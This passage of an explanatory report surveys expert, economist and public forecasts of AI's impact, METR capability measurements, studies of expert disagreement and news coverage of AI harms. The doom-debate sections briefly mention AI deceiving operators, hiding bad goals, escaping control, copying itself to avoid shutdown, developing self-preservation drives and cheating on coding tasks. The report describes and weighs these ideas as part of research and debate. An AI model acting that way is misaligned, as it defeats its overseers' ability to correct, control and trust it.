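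We also can't tell from a single precedent how often level 10 events happen. The electricity forecast is therefore a reasonable starting point, but a poor guide once there is direct evidence about what AI can do.

### What the expert panel expects

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel provides the best record of how likely experts think different outcomes are. The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed the panel every month or so since June 2025. At launch it had 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Twenty of the industry members worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The panel also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Most of the public members were keen participants in earlier research, and the Institute weights their answers to resemble the US population.

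Between 20 April and 11 May 2026 the Institute asked each panellist to spread 100 percent across the levels of Silver's scale, according to how large they thought AI's impact would be by 2040. On average the experts gave 35 percent to level 8 (a technology of the century, such as electricity), 24 percent to level 9 and 11 percent to level 10 (an impact like that of human intelligence). The superforecasters' answers were close, at 34, 23 and 8.5 percent, so both groups thought AI would probably reach at least level 8. Both also thought level 8 the most likely single level, but the experts thought AI as likely to exceed it as to land there.

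The Forecasting Research Institute had asked the same question in the summer of 2025, so it could compare people who answered both times.

| Group | Mean level, summer 2025 | Mean level, spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Because the scale is logarithmic, the differences are larger than they look. The 0.81-level gap between experts and the public in 2026 corresponds to a factor of about 6.5, up from about 4.8 in 2025. Superforecasters, who began as the more sceptical group, raised their estimate by a factor of about 2.5 in nine months. Their most common top choice moved from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century". The share of experts whose top choice was level 8 rose from 38 to 53 percent.

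Individual answers changed much more than the averages did. In under a year, 15 percent of people raised their forecast by more than one level and 11 percent lowered it by more than one level, so about a quarter changed their estimate of AI's impact by a factor of ten or more. Some had presumably learned something, but part of the change must come from people struggling to answer a question that has no units.

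The averages also don't show how much the experts differ. According to Murphy and colleagues, about half the variation in the panel's forecasts is disagreement between experts, and the other half is each expert's own uncertainty. An average of 11 percent for level 10 could mean that every expert says 11 percent, or that a tenth of them are nearly certain and the rest think it almost impossible. The variation suggests something in between. The experts' field makes little difference. In the first three surveys, computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists differed significantly in only 32 of 408 comparisons, hardly more than chance would produce.

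The panel expects AGI later than most headlines suggest. The median expert saw an 80 percent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance of it happening before 2039 and a 75 percent chance before 2065. Superforecasters gave the same 80 percent and a median of 2047. Together, the experts' two answers imply roughly a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039 and 40 percent by 2050, so the chance doesn't reach 50 percent until after 2050. This calculation is crude because it multiplies medians from separate questions, but it explains how the panel can consider AGI likely this century and level 10 unlikely by 2040.

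Other experts give earlier dates for an even more demanding milestone. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked 1,580 AI researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, gives the median date as 2042, compared with 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2047 in 2023. But when AI Impacts asked when machines could automate every occupation, the median was 2098. Since an occupation is surely made up of tasks, the 56-year gap is puzzling, as AI Impacts also found, and is a good reason not to rely heavily on any one date.

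The panel also estimated the chance that AI will directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of the world's people, a question described in Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the experts' answers as 0.3 percent by 2030 and 2 percent by 2050. It contrasts them with Amodei's 25 percent, which it treats as a chance of human extinction within a few decades.

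Forecasters have mostly been too cautious about AI's test scores. In late 2025 the median expert thought the best AI would score 14 percent on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026, and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this was five problems out of 15, so the score should impress people less than it did. But experts and superforecasters had also underestimated progress on three older tests.

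Forecasters who underestimated AI's test scores didn't necessarily underestimate its impact. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this record of fast progress on tests and slow effects outside them. Still, forecasters who keep underestimating test scores should probably move their dates for capable AI earlier, and level 10 requires capable AI.

### Why the public expects a smaller impact and a worse one

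In the same 2026 survey, 57.5 percent of experts and 69.8 percent of superforecasters expected AI's impact on the United States over 20 years to be positive, against 42 percent of the public. The public, which expects the smallest impact from AI, is also the least hopeful about it. These views are consistent because a large impact can be harmful. Social media is at level 7, for example, and many people think it has done more harm than good.

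The most likely explanation is that the benefits people hope for require much better AI than the harms they fear. Curing cancer or doubling the pace of science would take systems that don't exist yet, but existing AI can already make fake videos, give wrong answers confidently and replace helpline staff. Someone who doubts that AI will improve much therefore expects few of the benefits but most of the harms.

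On human abilities, the panel's experts and public agreed about what AI would make worse but disagreed about what it would improve, much as they did about elections and productivity in Pew's surveys. Among experts, 72.7 percent expected AI to make people better at solving problems, compared with 48.6 percent of the public. For making difficult decisions, the figures were 58.3 and 36.9 percent, and 39 percent of the public expected people to get worse. But 68.4 percent of experts and 66.7 percent of the public expected people to get worse at forming meaningful relationships, compared with 50.9 percent of superforecasters.

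Doubt about the technology can't be the only explanation, though. In the study of economic effects discussed next, the public and AI experts thought substantial AI progress by 2030 about equally likely. Some people seem to expect powerful AI but also expect the gains to go to others. In the same study, 57.1 percent of the public supported a government job guarantee, compared with 13.7 percent of economists. One would expect such public support if people think the market won't provide for them.

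Group averages can't show whether the same individuals expect both a small impact and a bad one, so settling the question would require checking individual responses. The panel's public members are also unusual, since their 42 percent is far above the 16 or 17 percent Pew finds. The panel therefore probably understates how much more hopeful experts are than the public.

### What economists expect

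Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The questionnaire took eight hours on average, and experts earned $100 an hour. Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, funded the research. Only 147 of the 4,866 invited experts finished, and the economists who did were younger and less often cited than those who didn't. Reweighting the economists' answers by experience and region changed little.

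The survey separated what AI can do from what it does to the economy. It described three scenarios for 2030, and respondents judged how likely each one was, then how fast the economy would grow in it. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the moderate one, it can do almost any freelance programming job that takes a person five days, and robots wash dishes as fast as people. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, does years of research in days and writes prizewinning books.

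Economists gave the rapid world a 14 percent chance, the moderate one 47 percent and the slow one 39 percent. The public gave the rapid world an 18 percent chance. The table shows each group's median forecast of annual US growth over the five years leading up to 2030 and to 2050, first overall and then assuming the rapid world.

| Group | 2030, overall | 2030, rapid | 2050, overall | 2050, rapid |
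|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The economists forecast 3.5 percent annual growth if machines became better than people at most things, a rate the United States last sustained for a decade between 1992 and 2001. An economy growing at that rate doubles in about 20 years, compared with 28 years at 2.5 percent and a little over 13 at the AI experts' forecast of 5.3 percent. If AI progressed this rapidly, the economists thought the share of adults working or looking for work would fall from about 62 percent to 55 percent by 2050, with AI responsible for about half the drop, or ten million jobs. They also expected the richest tenth of households to hold 80 percent of the country's wealth, as they last did in 1939.

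These changes are about as large as electricity's, so the economists in effect reject the last step of the intelligence argument. They granted superhuman AI for the sake of argument and still didn't predict a new epoch. Other economists' forecasts vary widely. Karger and colleagues cite Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who gave roughly even odds to "explosive" growth by 2100 if AI can broadly replace human labour, and Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term. The surveyed economists were also uncertain. Their range for growth in 2050 in the rapid world was 1 to 7 percent, with a one-in-five chance that growth would fall outside it.

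It is hard to know how much to trust the 3.5 percent figure. Economists know the record of past technologies, but none of those could do most jobs, so their knowledge may not apply here. Some may also have struggled to take the rapid world literally. If AI could do nearly everything a person can, as cheaply and reliably, it's not obvious what would hold growth down to the rate of the 1990s, unless law or a shortage of power and chips kept people from using it. The instructions allowed for such limits by reminding respondents that the worlds described AI's abilities, not its adoption.

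### The evidence of late 2026

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

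METR also uses a stricter standard, the length of task a model completes 80 percent of the time. In the spring, the panel's median expert expected this to reach eight hours in 2030, the median superforecaster in 2028 and the median member of the public in 2037. In May it was already 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. If it doubles as fast as the ordinary time horizon, it would reach eight hours by about October 2026. This is a rough projection because METR has changed its tasks since May, but all three groups' forecasts were probably years too late.

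Models do much worse on tasks whose answers can't be checked quickly. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. This may be because reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding right answers, works best when a computer can recognise a right answer. Kapoor wasn't surprised that the models fell short on open-ended tasks, and welcomed the change in what METR measures.

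Forecasting is an awkward case for that reading because it takes judgement and forecasts can eventually be checked. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that in September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament, for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth, and humans third and fourth. One tournament doesn't show that AI meaningfully outperforms trained people, and Narayanan and Kapoor were also comparing AI with teams of people using software. Still, their prediction looks much less likely to hold than it did.

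Evidence from inside AI companies is mixed. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer Naam, uses OpenAI's figures on how its staff use AI. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that AI handled reliably in their work grew far more slowly than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict. If adoption lags even at OpenAI, where the staff are experts and nobody needs a regulator's approval, it will lag more at a hospital, as the normal-technology argument implies. But these figures may understate what AI can do, because people give a new assistant short tasks until they trust it.

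METR found that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI itself probably accounts for most of the acceleration, and METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing. Zvi (thezvi) summarizes these findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, where RSI means recursive self-improvement, the process Good described. He thinks they put the world several months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*.

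Outsiders can't check much of this evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic blacked out most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details would help others go faster. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research but says it is hard to tell by how much. METR also concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own. A doubling with people still in charge of the key steps supports the intelligence argument, but a very good tool would also produce that result.

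This evidence has led some observers to expect much faster progress. Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he cites the speed of AI's progress in mathematics as a major reason. Results in mathematics are easier to check than those in almost any other subject, so his forecast assumes that the gains will spread to subjects where checking is hard. METR's tests of judgement support that assumption only weakly so far.

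Erdil, who co-wrote the work on explosive growth, is more cautious about dates. In a debate that Patel published on 27 November, Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median of 2040 for full automation. Erdil's position still differs from the normal-technology view, because Erdil thinks that AI able to replace human labour could transform the economy entirely, but expects it to take longer to arrive. A survey that asked only about level 10 by 2040 would make Erdil's and Kapoor's views look closer than they are.

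### Which observations would separate the three views

The gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on tasks without them would be better evidence than another record on a programming test, which people in all three camps expect. If METR's staff start to find AI-designed tests useful, and models become as good at choosing research directions as they now are at writing code, a main obstacle to machines that improve themselves will be gone. If the gap is still wide in 2028, after several more generations of models, proponents of the intelligence argument will need a new explanation of how AI gets past it.

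The speed-up inside AI companies is the most direct test of Good's intelligence explosion. For an explosion to occur, the twofold speed-up METR found would have to grow to threefold and then fourfold, with AI responsible for more of it each time. If it stayed near twofold, that would suggest that improvements get harder to find about as fast as AI gets better at finding them. Outsiders could tell which is happening only if companies let evaluators publish the speed-up figures.

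Narayanan and Kapoor's view and the economists' are both compatible with very capable AI, but they could be told apart by how fast AI spreads through regulated work and how fast the economy grows. Suppose that by the early 2030s hospitals, courts and power companies let AI make consequential decisions without a person approving each one. Narayanan and Kapoor would have been wrong about the pace of adoption, since they expect it to take decades in that kind of work. If growth then stayed around 3 percent, the economists would still have been right about the size of the effect. If growth passed 5.5 percent and stayed there, it would exceed even the range that economists gave for 2030 in the rapid world, and there would be a very strong case that AI's impact goes beyond electricity's. Slow adoption with ordinary growth would be consistent with both views, and others could still disagree about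 when larger effects would arrive.

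## Why do experts disagree with one another?

Growth figures and adoption records from the 2030s could settle part of the argument about how large AI's impact will be. Whether evidence can settle the rest depends on the kind of disagreement. A reporter can look for figures when economists disagree about how many translators have lost work to AI, but figures won't help much with a dispute between two psychologists over whether a chatbot can be a friend, because they may already agree about everything the chatbot does.

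Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to sort experts' disagreements about AI in two- to three-hour interviews from Lex Fridman's podcast, whose guests include AI researchers, company heads and critics of the industry. They treat an opinion as a conclusion that rests on premises and distinguish five kinds of premise.

| Kind of premise | Example from the interviews | What could settle a clash |
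|---|---|---|
| Fact | Companies train AI on computers connected to the internet (the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky) | Collecting data |
| Forecast | AI will make many jobs go away (Sam Altman of OpenAI) | Waiting, and updating as evidence comes in |
| Cause | Automation widens gaps in wealth (the investor Ray Dalio) | Research that tests the mechanism |
| Definition | True connection means being deeply seen and understood (Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the chatbot company Replika) | Working out what each side means by the word |
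| Value | Human company is preferable to AI company (the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman) | Negotiation |

### From interviews to points of disagreement

Koçak and colleagues used language models to summarise what each guest said about AI's risks and effects in 491 episodes released between April 2018 and March 2026. They left out Fridman's remarks. DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude each did every task separately, then OpenAI's GPT-4.1 compared their work with the source and made the final decision.

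The models extracted the guest's conclusions and premises from each summary, and added any premise that an argument needed but the guest hadn't stated. Huberman, for example, worried about AI personas on dating platforms because he prefers real human interaction, and the models added the premise that replacing such interaction with AI is undesirable. This produced 1,943 conclusions about AI risk, most with four to seven premises. Guests nearly always stated their facts and forecasts, but they left about 40 percent of their values and definitions unsaid, presumably because these seemed obvious to them.

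The models then paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones on the same subject, including conclusions by guests who had never met, and assessed whether one person could hold both. Only 26 percent of the 1,030 pairs about AI and human relationships and 37 percent of the 2,358 pairs about jobs conflicted, compared with 82 percent of the 9,182 pairs about extinction. For each conflicting pair, the models looked for premises that contradicted each other and assessed which contradictions would remain if the speakers settled the others. Koçak and colleagues call these remaining contradictions "roots".

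### LeCun and Yampolskiy

Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy are both prominent AI researchers, but they disagree sharply about existential risk from AI. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, gives Yampolskiy's p(doom) as 99 percent and LeCun's as effectively zero.

LeCun told Fridman that superintelligence will come gradually. He said engineers will build systems as smart as a cat, then smarter ones, and add safeguards at each stage, much as they made jet engines safer over decades without a general theory of safety. He also said many companies will build AI at once, so people can use the good systems against any that go rogue. Yampolskiy compared permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He said there is no second chance with existential risks, and that control would take the most complex software ever written, running without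 a single bug for a century or more. He added that a system that rewrites itself could store parts of its code elsewhere.

The models found seven contradictions between these arguments, three of them roots:

- Will AI improve slowly enough for safeguards to keep up? (forecast)
- Could good AI systems make a catastrophic failure recoverable? (cause)
- Defences have followed past technological breakthroughs, but does that history apply to a failure nobody survives? (labelled as fact)

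Both men think extinction would be unacceptable, and they broadly agree about the current state of the technology. They disagree about speed and about whether people could undo a serious failure.

The models' explanation that the other four contradictions stem from disagreement about speed is doubtful. Even if Yampolskiy accepted that AI will improve slowly, he could still think that nobody can guarantee the safety of a system that rewrites its own code, because his argument is about how long the guarantee has to last. His claim that permanent safety is impossible to guarantee may not even conflict with LeCun's view that the risk is manageable. Someone could believe both, just as most people think the risk of flying is manageable even though nobody can guarantee that planes will never crash. The two would then differ over how much safety is enough for a technology that might end human life,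 which is partly a question of values.

### Extinction, jobs and relationships

If contradictions were distributed randomly among premises, each kind of premise would make up the same share of the roots as of all premises. The table shows the percentage of roots of each kind, with the percentage expected by chance in brackets.

| Kind of premise | Extinction | Jobs | Relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
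| Cause | 40 (29) | 38 (29) | 42 (24) |
| Forecast | 26 (11) | 48 (19) | 11 (12) |
| Fact | 19 (39) | 8 (34) | 7 (34) |
| Value | 11 (17) | 7 (16) | 30 (26) |
| Definition | 4 (5) | 0 (2) | 10 (4) |

Guests cited facts most often, but facts were the root of their disagreements at most half as often as chance would predict. On extinction, two thirds of the root disagreements were about causes and forecasts. On jobs, nearly half were about forecasts. The economist Paul Krugman told Fridman that robots weren't taking all the jobs, while the investor Kai-Fu Lee expected modest losses for five years and rapid ones after that. Time will settle much of that dispute, but not all of the one between Altman and Dalio. Both expect machines to eliminate jobs. They disagree about whether the gains will spread without government action, and whether a change that is good on average is acceptable when it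 badly harms many people.

Values and definitions matter more in the debate about relationships. Kuyda said that 80 percent of conversations with Replika make users feel better immediately. Huberman's argument is compatible with that figure, because it concerns whether comfort from an artificial friend is worth as much as comfort from a human one. However, this debate had only 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions, so the extra weight of values and definitions could be due to chance.

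Ten guests argued that extinction isn't a serious worry because there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence. METR's 2026 measurements make that argument harder to defend than it was when most of them spoke.

### What the interviews leave out

All of this comes from one podcast, whose host, Fridman, chose the guests and likes technical explanations. Parliamentary hearings or trade union meetings would probably contain more argument about values. The interviews also took place years apart. Dalio's was about three years before Altman's, so some of the apparent disagreement may be due to the passage of time.

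Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that they study the reasons people state, which may not be the reasons they hold. They answer the worry that guests kept quiet about their values by saying that the models recover unstated premises, and that a separate project that brought opposing experts together also found little moral conflict. The first answer is weak because a model fills a gap in an argument with whatever would make the argument coherent, which may not be the speaker's real motive.

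Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation. However, they compared the arguments only with the models' summaries, and they didn't check how the models later labelled the contradictions. Some labels are odd. For example, the models classified as a fact the historian Yuval Noah Harari's statement that AI designed to win people's intimacy functions as a psychological and social weapon of mass destruction.

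For anyone interested in journalism, the method's most important limitation is that it counts only contradictions. If one guest talks about cancer research and another about deepfakes, the method finds no factual disagreement, because both sets of facts can be true. Entman called the choice of which facts to mention framing. The low numbers for facts therefore show that the guests seldom contradicted one another's facts, but not that they were considering the same ones.

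### Eight weeks of argument

Experts who talk to each other can clear up misunderstandings that would remain in a transcript. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (2024) describes a study in which people who disagreed worked together to find out why. In April and May 2023, 22 people spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing about whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two subject experts. The 11 concerned participants were all subject experts, recommended by staff of Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by members of the effective altruism movement, many of whom worry about AI. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

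The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Many participants said the arguments weren't what changed their minds. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding can't explain much of the remaining gap.

The organisers also asked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be answered by 2030 and would most change people's minds. The answer to one of the best cruxes would be expected to narrow the gap by about 5 percent, or roughly one percentage point out of more than 20. Economic effects and many measures of AI progress made poor cruxes, although they take up much of the public argument.

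The concerned and sceptical groups agreed on more than their headline forecasts would lead a reader to expect. Both gave about a 90 percent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450. Over the next thousand years, the concerned group gave a 40 percent chance of a severe outcome, such as extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being, and the sceptics gave 30 percent. Much of the disagreement about 2100 therefore concerns how quickly the world will change once powerful AI exists.

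Later surveys fit this pattern. The Forecasting Research Institute's study of the economy found that experts disagreed about long-run outcomes mainly because they had different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do, and less because they disagreed about how soon it would arrive. The researchers note that this contradicts a common view of the debate. In the institute's mid-2026 survey on catastrophe, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk by leaving less time to adapt. The median expert put the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2 percent if progress is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid. Forecasters disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective rules before a catastrophe, which is close to LeCun and Yampolskiy's question about second chances.

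The 2023 groups also had different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants pointed out that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one, such as humans, arrives. They were also more willing to trust arguments with many theoretical steps. One reader of the Institute's summary suggested that their position requires such arguments, since anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that this one's failure to persuade a group of proven forecasters is a bad sign. Both points seem right, but they don't settle how large the risk is.

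One of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. Following well-informed colleagues is often sensible, but if people on each side wait for their peers to do so first, good arguments will spread slowly.

### Can anyone test the case for doom?

Koçak and colleagues concede that a dispute about what counts as evidence doesn't fit neatly into the five kinds of premise, but such a dispute is central to the disagreement over extinction. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) attack *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that today's training methods produce AI with alien preferences, and that once such an AI is stronger than people, it will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences.

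Barnett and colleagues reply that a theory about today's methods should make predictions about today's models. Millions of people use those models daily and rarely catch them plotting. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that friendly behaviour proves little, because companies train models to appear friendly. Barnett and colleagues object that, by that reasoning, a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone. They think the bad behaviour the book cites, such as cheating on coding tasks and antisemitic outbursts, looks human rather than alien. They conclude that the theory can fit any observation, so it explains events only after they happen.

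An example shows what is right in this objection. Suppose a reader gives the theory a 20 percent chance of being true. Suppose also that models would behave well at this stage 99 percent of the time if the theory is false, and 90 percent of the time if it is true, since a clever system with bad goals would hide them. Seeing good behaviour then lowers the reader's 20 percent only to about 18.5. Good behaviour is therefore weak evidence against the theory, as Yudkowsky and Soares maintain, but it isn't evidence for it, and Barnett and colleagues can fairly ask where the 20 percent came from.

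Readers who replied to the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum said that the disagreement came from reasoning. Some dangerous behaviour may not appear until models are very capable, so its absence now is what we would expect if the argument were right. When researchers produce such behaviour in a laboratory, critics dismiss the setting as artificial. Another reader thought discussing alien preferences was a distraction, because a single human who became superintelligent would also be dangerous to everyone with different wishes.

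A claim that nobody can test yet may still be true. But the objection does weaken the confidence of the book's title, since a long untested argument can justify worry much more easily than near-certainty. The objection also applies to the other side. Barnett and colleagues expect developers to make powerful AI safe the way engineers made cars and planes safe, by fixing problems as they appear. They cite the progress from GPT-1 to GPT-5, whose makers could correct each failure after seeing it. Nobody has tested whether that works on a system that can resist correction. Each side also has a stake in the debate. Yudkowsky and Soares have a book to sell. Barnett and colleagues published their essay on the website of their own AI company, Mechanize, and write that the company's critics say its work will destroy the world.

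Parts of the case for doom are already testable, although the investor Marc Andreessen told Fridman that arguments for existential risk lack testable hypotheses. In his own interview, Yudkowsky described specific steps towards disaster, including an AI deceiving its operators, finding security flaws and escaping its makers' control. In the adversarial collaboration, one of the strongest cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI can copy itself and avoid being shut down. The sceptics said such a finding would shift their views, and the concerned participants said its absence would make them less worried.

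### Do employer and field predict an expert's view?

Knowing where an expert works helps only a little in predicting their views, as Pew's small gap between company experts and academics suggested. Among Fridman's guests, companies' technical staff had a little over half the odds academics had of reaching a pessimistic conclusion rather than a neutral one, according to Koçak and colleagues. Company leaders were also more likely than academics to be optimistic. In the Forecasting Research Institute's economic study, differences between groups were much smaller than differences within them.

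Specialising in AI safety predicts experts' views much more strongly. Field asked AI experts to rate statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers averaged 1.57 for "catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for industry staff. They averaged 1.29 for the claim that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 2.93 for academics and 2.71 for industry staff. The three groups gave similar ratings to the claim that drives for self-preservation will emerge in advanced AI, averaging 3.71, 3.35 and 3.36 respectively. The groups differ mainly about whether people could stop such a system, as LeCun and Yampolskiy do.

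Field sees two clusters of belief, one treating AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, similarly describes part of the public debate as a contest between rival pictures of what AI is. The least worried of Field's respondents were the least familiar with ideas from safety research. Sixty-three percent of the sample had never heard of, or knew only the name of, instrumental convergence, the prediction that AI systems with very different goals will seek some of the same things along the way, such as staying switched on.

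Field suggests that unfamiliarity affects how people judge the risk, but the reverse could also be true, since people who find the danger implausible have little reason to read about it. The most worried respondents knew slightly less about practical machine learning. The survey was also small, with 111 replies from 1,090 people invited. At most about ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship programme to which Field belonged.

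### Quoting one expert from each side

Field's results suggest that expert views on catastrophic risk overlap more than a pair of opposing quotations would imply. Forty-three percent of respondents agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, and 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth agreed with both. If a reporter accurately quotes LeCun saying that the risks are overstated and Yampolskiy saying that control is impossible, readers may still conclude that experts are split evenly between two camps. A survey median would help readers place the two men. On the slightly different question of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, the panel's typical expert is much closer to LeCun's near-zero than to Yampolskiy's 99 percent, though still well above zero.

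A reporter could learn more by asking both experts the same question about the point on which they disagree. On extinction, the reporter might ask whether people would get a warning they could act on, and what test result in the next few years would change each expert's mind. If neither can name one, the reporter should tell readers that too. On jobs, the reporter could ask for a forecast with a number and a date, and check it later. On AI companions, Kuyda and Huberman could both be right about the facts, so asking what they count as friendship would be more useful than asking who is correct.

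## How do news outlets portray AI risk, and which coverage pays?

Most published stories about AI are about something other than extinction, such as a new product, a deepfake or a round of job cuts. But a reporter who pairs LeCun with Yampolskiy makes extinction look like the main argument about AI. Researchers have counted AI stories in several ways, and their counts are much better evidence of what outlets publish than of why they publish it.

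### What the stories are about

In the decades before ChatGPT, newspaper coverage of AI was mostly optimistic. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) had online raters judge the attitude toward AI in 30 years of *New York Times* articles. Optimistic articles consistently outnumbered pessimistic ones, by roughly two or three to one, and both kinds became far more common after 2009.

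Companies supplied much of the material for AI stories in six British news outlets, which Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen examined for *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018). Nearly 60 percent of the stories were about a company's product, initiative or announcement. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Right-leaning outlets wrote more about automation, investment and national security, while left-leaning outlets wrote more about discrimination and privacy.

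Coverage of AI has since grown greatly. Simon (2026), in *AI coverage 1, Climate coverage 0*, searched more than 1,600 English-language outlets and found that AI stayed at around 10 percent of coverage from January 2025 to June 2026, while climate change received very little. Some of the growth may be relabelling. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, point out that entrepreneurs and journalists use the term "AI" to attract attention to their work, so a story once described as being about software may now be described as being about AI.

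Allaham and colleagues provide the most detailed breakdown of the harms that outlets report. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to analyze the 31,252 articles they could retrieve from January 2022 to October 2024. It classified 12,385 articles (40 percent) as describing at least one harmful effect of AI on people or society, 8,550 (27 percent) as describing only effects that weren't harmful, and the remaining third as describing no effect.

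The model then sorted the harms into seven categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 earlier lists of risks. On 300 harms that the researchers had sorted by hand, it scored 0.90 on a measure where 1 is perfect. The table shows the percentage of each country's harm-reporting articles that mentioned each of the four categories with the most clearly distinct subjects. An article could mention several categories.

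| Country | Economy, inequality and environment | Deliberate misuse | Discrimination and toxic content | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 37 | 31 | 20 | 20 |
| United Kingdom | 37 | 38 | 21 | 18 |
| India | 29 | 35 | 16 | 16 |
| Australia | 35 | 39 | 21 | 22 |
| Israel | 25 | 35 | 26 | 15 |
| South Africa | 45 | 33 | 24 | 19 |

Harms that people can already point to dominate coverage of AI risk in every country. The differences between countries are moderate, and the researchers didn't claim the local knowledge needed to explain them.

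An outlet's political leaning made a larger difference. Among American articles that reported harm, 43 percent of those in right-leaning outlets covered misuse, compared with 36 percent in left-leaning outlets, as rated by the website Media Bias Fact Check. For discrimination or toxic content, the figures were 36 and 25 percent. Right-leaning outlets covered discrimination more because they often meant discrimination against conservatives. One of their examples was Google's Gemini drawing America's founders as people of colour. Left-leaning outlets wrote about mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour and a pregnant woman whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match. Readers who agree that "AI is biased" could therefore have opposite complaints in mind. But right-leaning outlets supplied only about 460 of the 7,893 American articles, so a few busy websites could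 have shifted their figures.

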